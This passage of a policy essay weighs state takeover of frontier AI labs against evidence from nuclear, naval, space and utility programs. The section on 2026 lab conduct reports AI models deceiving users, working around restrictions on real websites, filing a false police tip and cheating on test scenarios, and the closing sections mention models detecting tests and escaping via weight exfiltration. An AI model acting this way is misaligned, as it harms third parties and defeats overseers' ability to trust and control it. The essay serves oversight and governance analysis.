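Hart and colleagues also assume that the hidden loss never exceeds the savings. That seems wrong for a lab that saves a month of testing and loses control of a model. If θ is 1.5, the total under private ownership is −5, while a public owner would refuse the cut and still get 1.75 from quality improvements. This is the model's best argument for a takeover, and it depends on the basic version's assumption that the official who negotiates wants exactly what society wants.

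### Officials with deadlines

If the official instead ignores the hidden loss altogether, the public total at θ = 0.9 falls only from 1.77 to 1.70. The public owner's advantage at high θ comes mostly from weak incentives. Nobody in the state lab gains much by rushing, so people there rush little even when nobody is watching for harm.

A government that took over frontier labs to stay ahead of China would create strong incentives for speed by setting deadlines and promoting the director who met them. If the director gains as much from speed as a private owner would, and the official ignores the hidden loss, the public lab makes the same cuts as the private one and still does less to improve quality. The total at θ = 0.9 is then −1.45, worse than the private lab's −0.2. So the model supports a takeover only if people in the state project can work slowly without being penalized.

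Secrecy also weakens the result. In the model, the official can see b(e), though no court could verify it, so the manager has to bargain over it. In a real lab, the people who ran a shortened test may be unsure how much risk the shortening added. If secrecy rules or fear for their careers keep them from telling the official their doubts, he approves cuts without knowing the risks.

Competition with a rival state makes saving time more valuable. An official who believes that an adversary is three months behind will see a week's delay for testing as a serious loss, and he may sincerely have the public's interest in mind. The model can represent this with a larger c(e), but it can't show whether he is right.

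Hart and colleagues also consider two cases in which the government is not public-spirited. A politician who takes bribes privatizes too much, because a prison company will pay more for a lucrative contract than a warden will pay for his job, while one who courts public-sector unions privatizes too little. Both problems could arise with AI, because companies lobby hard and a state project would have jobs, data centers and contracts to hand out.

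They favor private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and the government can write performance requirements into the contract, but they favor the state for holding weapons. A private owner of nuclear missiles could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, and the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, but it can fire a suspect general at once. A frontier model resembles both cases in some ways. However, the Fable order reached Anthropic two hours after the company refused a request, so the US government can already act against a private lab without waiting for a breach.

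"The Proper Scope of Government" leans toward public ownership of prisons, but its evidence is thin. The company ESMOR submitted a low bid and won the contract to run a detention center in New Jersey for the immigration service. It hired former warehouse guards, as the contract allowed, and broke the contract by skimping on training. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had staff on the premises but did not enforce the contract's terms. In Tennessee, a privately run prison reported 214 injuries over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly and attributed the gap partly to differences in reporting.

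### Public and private owners under the same rules

Much better data exist for pollution and drinking water. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) used US Environmental Protection Agency records to compare public and private owners that do the same work. It covered about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Its statistical models adjusted for state, year, size, earlier violations, and the income and makeup of the local population.

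| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air rules | About 9% more likely |
| Serious, often persistent, breach of air rules | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | About 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results | About 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely |

The absolute differences are small. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break the air rules in a given year. Across all types of large air polluters combined, the gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Regulators also seemed less willing to take formal action against public water utilities, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

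The figure on water testing is the most relevant to AI labs. A utility can violate health standards because its river is dirty, through no fault of its staff, but failures to take samples and report results on time come from management. The duties that legislators now want to impose on labs are also mostly to test and report.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the incentives of utilities and their regulators. A private utility can usually recover the cost of compliance from its customers, while a public one has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Fining a public body takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and closing it is seldom an option. A public body can also appeal to allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, Congress exempted the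 dam. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst reported the same tendency under the Clean Water Act. Public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the act, although that share exaggerates the difference between public and private owners because towns run so many of the sewage plants. Davies and Probst also ranked the Energy Department's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problem.

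Most of the water utilities belonged to local governments, and a town waterworks short of money is very different from a national AI project with a huge budget. The reluctance to punish would probably still apply, though, and might be stronger. A Commerce Department official who can switch off Anthropic's product in an afternoon would find it much harder to switch off the president's own laboratory. Konisky cautioned against reading the study as a simple case for privatization. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he warned that selling public services can reduce accountability, and he suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as another remedy.

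### Nuclear plants, railways and mines

A sale or a privatization is a better test, because the same plants and tracks stay in use under new owners. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had earned regulated prices that largely covered their costs, whereas the buyers sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the ones that were sold.

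Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Output rose by about 10 percentage points over the same period, so the improvement did not come from running the plants less. Hausman's explanation is that unsafe events tend to lead to long shutdowns, which are expensive for a company that depends on sales for its income. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

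This result is weaker than it first looks. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms in the same journal. Even in Lei and Tsai's analysis, the sales did not make the reactors measurably more dangerous, contrary to what opponents had predicted.

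Most of the sellers were also companies. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney 2019) describes the reactors as going from regulated utilities with private investors to independent producers with a stronger profit motive. The study is therefore evidence on whether profit makes operators careless, but it tells us little about the state as an owner.

In a summary for general readers, Hausman (2014) added two cautions that matter more for AI than the estimates do. First, nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so the study counts small events and assumes that their rate rises and falls with that chance. Second, the mechanism depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because an owner with limited liability won't otherwise take enough care. Frontier labs have no such regulator. The Commerce Department can stop a model's sale,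 but no agency routinely inspects training runs, and a lab can have a dangerous near miss internally without losing any sales.

Britain's railways come closer to a real test of state ownership. From April 1994 the government split British Rail, the state railway, into about 100 organizations and privatized it. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, studied almost all fatal accidents from 1967 to 2003. British Rail had been getting safer for decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited privatization with improvement that was already under way. Evans instead extended the state railway's downward trend in accidents past 1993 and compared the private railway's record with it. The private railway had fewer accidents of every class than the trend predicted. Deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because of a single 1999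 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London that killed 31 people.

A single crash reversed the result for deaths. With frontier AI, the worst event could matter more than all the others combined, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence of a lab's safety, whoever owned it.

The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) looked at Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and Europe and found no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety. Evans also prepared that review, so it isn't an independent check on the British case, and it found few studies to draw on. It adds that governments generally spent substantially more on safety regulation as they privatized. The railways may have stayed safe because the state inspected them better once it stopped running them.

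There is evidence from coal mining that the pursuit of profit can lead to deaths. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) compares American mines owned by companies listed on the stock market with mines owned by privately held companies. Neither group was state-owned. Safety deteriorated sharply in the listed companies' mines, mainly those where productivity rose most. The researchers found signs that shareholders could not see what managers were doing, and that private owners had ties to the local community. This is a reason to think Anthropic's planned stock market listing could affect safety as well as finance.

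The deaths in China's mines can't be attributed to private ownership alone. More than 6,000 miners died in 2003 by the official count, and most of the fatal accidents happened in small, mostly private mines. But inspectors hardly reached those mines, and desperate farmers worked in them with little equipment. State-owned mines tended to be larger and better supervised.

These records don't show that either public or private owners are generally more careful. Private operators did well where outsiders could shut them down and where accidents reduced their own income. AI labs only partly meet these two conditions.

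### How private labs behaved in 2026

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and Anthropic chose in the same month to put off its next big training run.

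OpenAI gave up weeks of sales of a finished product in a crowded market, which a simple story about profit would not predict. The decision also fits the model quite well. Customers leave when they notice an agent lying to them or straying from its task, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to care about these faults. The case is less informative about dangers that customers would not experience. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself. The federal government could have blocked a release with an export order, but no federal law required OpenAI to get anyone's approval first.

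Anthropic's trouble in October involved harm to outsiders. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

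In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect the incident and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The police were not Anthropic's customers, and the false tip did the company no harm until the story came out. Hart and colleagues' model predicts neglect in this situation, and Anthropic went two months without knowing what its own test had done, which is a long time. But Anthropic published the findings under its own name and then accepted a restriction that makes its testing harder. A lab interested only in the next quarter's sales would have had reasons to keep quiet.

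Britain's AI Security Institute, a state tester, had a similar accident in the same month, when models in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organizations. It has no product to sell or launch date to meet. Both organizations misjudged what the models would do once they were online, and changing the owner would not have corrected that.

The labs also differ widely. In early December the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8 percent.

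All of these models came from profit-seeking companies, two of them from the same company, so the profit motive can't explain why their cheating rates differ. OpenAI's competitors could presumably do whatever it did to get to 0.8 percent, and a rule requiring the same would reach the worst performers faster than a change of ownership would. But cheating on 25 test scenarios is a narrow measure, and a lab that knows the scenarios can train its models to pass them.

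The tracker weakens the case for a takeover in one respect. In the model, ownership matters because nobody can write the hidden loss into a contract. Once outsiders can measure part of that loss, a government can limit the cheating rate by law or in a purchasing contract, and buyers can compare labs. Outsiders need access to the AI models to do this, and it helps to have more than one lab to compare.

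## How state-run nuclear and space programs handled safety

For most of the Cold War, nobody outside the American nuclear weapons program could measure how dangerous its plants were. The federal government owned the plants, set their production targets, wrote their safety rules and classified much of what happened there. It also owned the Navy's submarine reactors, which have an excellent safety record, and the Space Shuttle, which lost two crews in accidents. Public ownership therefore can't explain why the three programs' safety records differ so much.

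### The plutonium core at Los Alamos

The US Army started the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, in 1942. The Library of Congress's *DNFSB*, a history of safety oversight at the weapons sites, describes the project as self-regulating. No outside agency checked its safety, and the people doing the work had great leeway to use their own judgment.

Some scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, stacked blocks by hand to measure how much plutonium or uranium it takes to sustain a chain reaction. A counter registered the neutrons as they neared that point. In the summer of 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson saw a colleague's counter light up the moment somebody switched it back on. A few more blocks could have been lethal. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) recounts that Wilson complained furiously to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer,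 but had to leave for the first bomb test the next day and let the matter drop.

On August 21 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a block onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. The laboratory then required a second person in the room, but the scientists kept working by hand. Nine months later Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core, using only a screwdriver to hold the gap open, when the screwdriver slipped. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, he stopped the reaction almost instantly by knocking the assembly apart with his hands. He died nine days later. Wilson believed that if he had pursued his complaint, "I might have saved the lives of two people."

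The hazard was easy to measure, and the experimenters had strong reason to be careful because they were risking their own lives. The war was also over by the time Slotin died. But nobody outside the group was responsible for forbidding the manual method, and the laboratory switched to remote control only after the second death.

### One agency to build the weapons and to police them

In January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the army. The law required it to produce nuclear weapons and to write and enforce the rules that protected people from that production. Its five commissioners, mostly lawyers and managers, were responsible for both.

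The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission kept the wartime arrangement in which the government owned the plants and companies such as DuPont and Monsanto ran them. The commission wrote safety orders into the contracts, but the contractors tended to treat them as goals to reach eventually. It could in theory cancel a contract over safety, but it depended on the contractor to meet its warhead targets and had too few qualified people to inspect the plants.

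In 1948 an expert panel warned the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission that its plants' practice of disposing of radioactive waste in tanks, in burial grounds and at sea would present "the gravest of problems" if it continued for decades. The commission had no duty to respond, and the plants went on storing and burying waste for decades.

The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the nuclear weapons plants and also regulated civilian nuclear power, so its handling of the two can be compared. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors but required a license for each one. The commission had to defend its licensing decisions in public, so it wrote measurable standards and hired more staff to apply them. Neighbors could demand a hearing, and courts could review the decision. The weapons plants needed no license, so the commission could set and change their rules without telling the public.

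As a result, the two kinds of reactor had different buildings. The early reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs, relied on a remote location and filtered ventilation. The commission's safety advisers accepted that, but they later called for commercial reactors to have containment, a thick structure that traps radioactive material if the reactor fails. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island, a commercial plant in Pennsylvania. The containment held, and there was no major release of radiation.

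Even on the civilian side, the commission was supposed to both promote and regulate the industry. During the 1960s, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced it as regulator, a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained that it was difficult to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". Congress broke up the commission in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new NRC took over regulating civilian reactors and had no duty to promote them.

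The weapons plants went to a different new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. It both ran the plants and regulated them, as the old commission had done. Congress had removed this conflict of interest from civilian power, where hearings and lawsuits had exposed it, but left it in weapons production, which was hidden from the public. After Three Mile Island, safety rules tightened much faster for civilian reactors than for the weapons plants.

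Independent regulation may have held back nuclear power in the United States. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and they ordered no new ones for decades afterward. High costs and public opposition contributed a lot to this decline, but people who fear that an outside regulator would stall AI development can reasonably cite it.

### Rocky Flats and Hanford

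At Rocky Flats, near Denver, Dow Chemical made plutonium cores for warheads under contract to the commission. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air, so workers handled them through gloves attached to sealed boxes. On September 11, 1957, plutonium in one box caught fire, and the flames spread to the flammable filters that were supposed to keep plutonium out of the air outside. Plutonium escaped, and the commission did not tell the plant's neighbors how much.

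On May 11, 1969, a larger plutonium fire broke out in another building at the plant. It spread along long, connected production lines of boxes shielded with plastic and pressed wood, and it came close to breaching the roof. It was one of the most expensive industrial accidents in the country up to that time. The plant had used flammable shielding despite its earlier plutonium fire, and no outside inspector had the power to object.

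Local scientists then tested the soil near the plant and found plutonium. The commission replied that the plutonium came mainly from leaking waste drums and the 1957 fire, not the recent one. Many residents learned about the earlier releases this way.

The Energy Department spent years resisting environmental laws at its weapons sites, claiming the Atomic Energy Act exempted it. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. Rockwell International, which had replaced Dow as the operator, later pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. No Energy Department official faced charges. The plant never resumed making plutonium cores, so a state-owned factory did eventually close because of its safety record, 32 years after its first serious fire.

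Hanford's nine reactors produced 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years. In the 1940s its managers were in such a hurry that they dissolved the used fuel before its short-lived radioactivity had decayed. This released nearly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine by the end of 1947, compared with fewer than 30 at Three Mile Island. The iodine falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid. In December 1949 the plant deliberately released more iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium production, but the public didn't learn about this until 1986.

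About 55 million gallons of waste from this work are still in underground tanks, according to *Hanford Cleanup* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a July report, GAO (2026) cited an Energy Department estimate that it would cost more than half a trillion dollars to finish cleaning up contamination from weapons production and energy research.

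Some of that bill reflects how the department manages the cleanup. GAO found the department could save up to $210 billion at Hanford alone by mixing the less radioactive tank waste into a concrete-like material. But much of the rest is the kind of hidden loss that Hart and colleagues modeled, and public ownership did not prevent it. The commission's officials heard about the harm in 1948 but approved the savings anyway, because these would help meet the warhead targets and the harm would fall on other people decades later.

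### A board that could only advise

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster and revelations about the aging weapons plants finally led Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, with five seats for nuclear safety experts. Lawmakers worried that a real regulator would delay weapons production enough to amount to unilateral disarmament, so they instead gave the board the power to investigate, issue subpoenas and make recommendations. The energy secretary has to answer a recommendation but may reject it.

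In the board's first two decades, successive secretaries accepted every formal recommendation it made. Its members were respected engineers, and a secretary who ignored them would have had to explain why in writing.

The past two years have been much worse. In January 2025 the board fell to two members, one short of a quorum, according to its inspector general (DNFSB OIG, 2025). By July 2026 only Patricia Lee remained, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. On July 10, Lee (2026) wrote to Congress that the Energy Department had explicitly denied eight requests for information in six months. She called the board's difficulties with access the most significant in its history.

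Several of the denials ended access the board had long had. Its staff can no longer join the regular call on which the weapons sites share safety problems. Reports from the Nevada site, where scientists run experiments with plutonium and explosives, now arrive with passages blacked out. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) brought this problem to wider attention in November. The board also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The review was meant to determine whether stray electricity could reach a nuclear explosive.

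The department said the material was preliminary, internal, or about facilities outside the board's remit. That may be fair for some of the schedules, but it is harder to accept for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, which the department also refused to hand over. Lee pointed out that the restrictions came while production at the sites was rising considerably and the department was rewriting its safety regulations.

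The law still entitles the board to prompt and unfettered access, but the board depends on the department's cooperation to get it, and the department owns everything the board wants to inspect.

### Rickover's reactors

The Navy's reactor program was also part of the Atomic Energy Commission, and it too oversaw its own safety. Hyman Rickover, an engineer and admiral, ran it from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the commission, which made it hard for either to overrule him. His office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for the reactors' design, manufacture, maintenance and eventual disposal, and for training their crews.

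Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. A shipyard that wanted to depart from a specification had to ask his engineers, who were not responsible for delivering the ship on time. He posted his own representatives at shipyards and contractors, and captains wrote to him directly about faults. He interviewed every officer who wanted to serve on a nuclear ship.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle disaster, compared NASA with Naval Reactors in some detail. The board was struck by how Naval Reactors treated dissent. Its leaders asked for minority opinions and bad news, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, they were expected to look for objections themselves. The director serves for at least eight years. The office keeps a written record of why each technical requirement exists, so that nobody drops one without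 knowing what it was for.

By 2003 the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and it has reported none since. GAO puts the cleanup cost for the four Energy Department sites that Naval Reactors uses at $6.5 billion, roughly 1 percent of the department's total. This comparison is crude because the Navy never had to extract plutonium by the ton, the process that produced most of the waste at Hanford.

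Rickover's office had the same double role as the commission's weapons division, so the double role can't be the whole explanation for Rocky Flats. One difference was that the Navy suffered from its own mistakes. A submarine's crew lives close to the reactor, and a serious accident in port could have ended the Navy's nuclear program, whereas a leaking tank at Hanford did not slow plutonium production. The Navy also needed reactors that kept working far from help, so reliability served the mission as well as safety.

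Rickover also worked with a stable technology. The Navy has used the same basic type of reactor since the 1950s, so each generation of engineers could learn from the mistakes of the last. Even so, the system was fragile because it depended so much on one stubborn man. After he retired, an executive order and then a law set the office's powers and gave its director a long term.

### After the Thresher

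Rickover had authority over the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and sprayed seawater on electrical equipment, causing the reactor to shut itself down. The shutdown protected the reactor but left the submarine without power, and the crew could not restart the reactor quickly enough or empty the ballast tanks to rise. Naval Reactors later developed a faster way to restart.

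Two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a program to ensure that submarines can keep water out and can surface if water gets in. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could go until it passed a new certification. Every critical part must have records, such as the metal's composition or a weld inspection, and a part without them counts as defective.

Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, managers handle cost and schedule, a technical authority is responsible for the requirements, and a separate office checks compliance. A manager who wants an exception needs the agreement of the other two. The Navy has lost one submarine since the program began in 1963, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification.

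The board investigating *Columbia* cited the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded nonprofit, as another example of an independent check. The corporation reviews Air Force rockets from the design stage and sends the Air Force a letter when it is satisfied that a rocket is ready. It gains nothing from a launch on schedule. Air Force rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Those are raw rates for different rockets and payloads, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the corporation's review.

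### Challenger and Columbia

The Space Shuttle had no equivalent of Rickover's engineers. NASA had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights and planned for 24 a year, but it managed only nine in 1985. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged these rings on flights since 1981. NASA eventually formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

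On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching *Challenger*. Cold stiffened the boosters' rubber seals, and the engineers had no experience with launches below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

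The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that schedule pressure had affected NASA's judgment and that no one had thought to invite a safety officer to the call about whether to launch. It also found that the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally the contractor had to prove that it was safe. The engineers had good reason to worry but very little data, and they were overruled.

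The commission recommended a safety office that would have direct authority over safety throughout NASA and be independent of the programs it checked. NASA created an office in July 1986, but its head never got that authority, and safety staff at the space centers were still funded by the programs they were supposed to judge. In 1990 the GAO concluded that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". In 1999 a review team warned that shuttle managers were using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force said that nobody independent had the authority to halt a mission. The shuttle program lost 40 percent of its budget and workforce during the 1990s, according to Warwick, and dropped tens of thousands of government inspections when it turned operations over to a single contractor.

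On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and they had always returned safely, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA headquarters had distributed a screensaver that counted down the days. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers saw no need for them because they had decided the foam was not a safety threat long before any analysis began. On February 1, during the return to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven people aboard.

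Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA already knew of a better safety model in Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 of its own people on the lessons of *Challenger*, and senior NASA managers had attended the 143rd session of its seminar. NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers in this way. A joint study of the Navy's methods began in August 2002, five months before *Columbia*'s last launch (NASA, 2003).

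Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, summed up the remedy by saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA then set up a technical authority separate from its program managers and had astronauts inspect the heat shield in orbit. The shuttle flew 22 more times without another loss before it retired in 2011. Those flights are too few to prove much, since the shuttle had flown 87 times without a loss between the two disasters.

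### What a state AI project would have

Careful programs differed from careless ones mainly in who had the authority to refuse, whether the program could tolerate delays, how long staff stayed, and whether anyone could measure a given fault.

| Program | Who could refuse to proceed | Could it wait? | People | Could anyone measure the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plants | Nobody outside the agency that set production targets | Rarely | Few qualified inspectors | Yes, but results stayed inside |
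| Naval Reactors | Engineers with no stake in the ship's delivery date | Usually | Directors serve at least eight years | Yes |
| SUBSAFE | A technical authority and a separate compliance office | Yes, ships stayed shallow until certified | Regular training on past losses | Yes, part by part |
| Space Shuttle | Nobody independent of the program | Only under pressure | Workforce cut by 40 percent in the 1990s | Yes, but managers stopped treating it as a fault |

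The faults in all four programs were physical, and engineers could look for them by counting neutrons, X-raying welds for cracks, and inspecting rubber rings for scorching. Nobody has an equivalent way to check alignment. Testers can count how often a model cheats on a set of tasks, as Gray Swan does, but no authority has set a passing score. A model that behaves well on those tasks may also behave differently elsewhere, or may have recognized that it was being tested.

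The independent authority that the Columbia board wanted would be harder to exercise in a state AI project. A SUBSAFE inspector can refuse certification by pointing to a missing weld record, but an AI safety chief would often have to refuse on judgment, with incomplete evidence, against a director trying to meet a deadline. The Thiokol engineers were in the same position the night before *Challenger* flew.

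The Navy requires whoever wants to proceed to prove that it is safe. Nobody agrees on what would count as proof for alignment, so a strict version of this rule would block every powerful model, while a loose one would produce a lot of paperwork. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the paperwork problem at NASA, where safety processes generated masses of data and "unwarranted consensus".

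Some AI hazards are much more like welds, though, because an inspector can check whether the weights sit only on approved machines, whether logs record everything a model does, and whether a test environment is connected to the internet. The July accidents at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both involved internet access during tests. If either test had needed a signature from somebody with no stake in it, that person might have asked what would happen if the model contacted a real police website. Either a state project or a law covering private labs could require such signatures.

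AI developers treat warning signs much as NASA treated foam strikes on the shuttle. They see models cheat, deceive or work around restrictions in nearly every generation, and they release most of them anyway, usually without serious harm. Each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve. A government takeover wouldn't interrupt that habit, since NASA, a government agency, developed it before losing both Challenger and Columbia.

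The pace of AI development would also make it hard to copy the Navy. Rickover's successors inherited decades of experience with one kind of reactor, whereas a leading lab replaces its best model several times a year. Experience with one model may not apply to the next. The project would also have to keep experts whom private companies were trying to hire, a problem the Navy could partly avoid because it trained its own.

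A state project's ability to wait would depend on why the government had taken over. Managers at the weapons plants were racing the Soviet Union, and shuttle managers were trying to keep promises to Congress. Both groups treated delay as failure, and managers of a project meant to beat China probably would too. Those running a project started after a frightening accident might be more willing to wait, at least for a few years, though NASA's caution after *Challenger* had worn off well before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

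An independent authority is the easiest of these features to create by law and, judging by the nuclear safety board, one of the easier ones to weaken. Presidents can leave its seats empty, and the agency it inspects controls the documents. This matters for AI because Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put its testing program in the Department of Energy, the agency the nuclear safety board inspects.

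## What secrecy protects and what it hides

When the Energy Department withheld documents from its own nuclear safety board, it described much of the material as preliminary or internal, and outsiders cannot check that description. A frontier lab under state control would probably disclose far less than a private lab does now. Its models would be harder to steal, but the secrecy would also hide faults from people who could have found or fixed them.

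### What a thief gets

Most of a lab's safeguards work only while the lab runs the model itself. The lab filters requests, watches for suspicious users and can withdraw the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the June order. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the filters or monitoring, and a modest amount of further training removes most refusals. Nobody can recall the copy, and a government that has spent years making the lab cautious might have no influence over how the copy is used.

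Theft also makes racing worse. A country that steals a model saves most of the time and money needed to train it, so the lab it robbed has a smaller lead and less time to stop for tests.

Stolen weights lose value as other developers catch up. In July 2026 the US testing center and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download. CAISI (2026) reported that the model performed well below the newest frontier models at hacking. Secrecy can preserve such a gap only until the next few open models arrive, but even a few months could give defenders time to fix their software.

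Logging every copy of the weights and limiting what can leave a data center over the network would hinder both a spy and a model trying to escape. These security measures don't require keeping the model's test failures secret.

### One target or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out both sides of the theft argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). In favor of merging the Western labs, they argue that there would be fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. A single project would also have more to spend on security than any one lab and could draw on the government's best protection.

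But a single government project would also be a more tempting target, so a rival state would attack it harder, and possibly sooner, before its defenses were ready. Some weak points grow in number with employees and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several smaller labs combined.

Suppose each of four labs has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. A merged project would do better on this measure unless it attracted attacks heavy enough to push its own risk above 59 percent. But if the thief wants only the best model, the merged project should be compared with the leading lab, whose risk is 20 percent, and a merger that attracted even slightly better spies would make theft more likely.

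Forethought's researchers could not tell which effect would be larger. They thought a merger was more likely to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have the strongest motive. They also pointed out that the government could provide strong security to several private labs, or require it of them. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for the state to help with security, but a much weaker reason for it to own the labs.

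### Five levels of security

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, a policy research organization. They identified 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels, based on the kind of attacker a lab at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
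| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

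Nevo and colleagues thought that labs would need years, and probably help from national security agencies, to reach the top level.

A year later, Harris and Harris (2025) judged in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The two brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, had interviewed more than 100 specialists. Lab insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights, and that executives at some top labs had dismissed their own researchers' calls for better security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the executives fully understood the danger, but expected at most a minor penalty for bad security and thought they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race.

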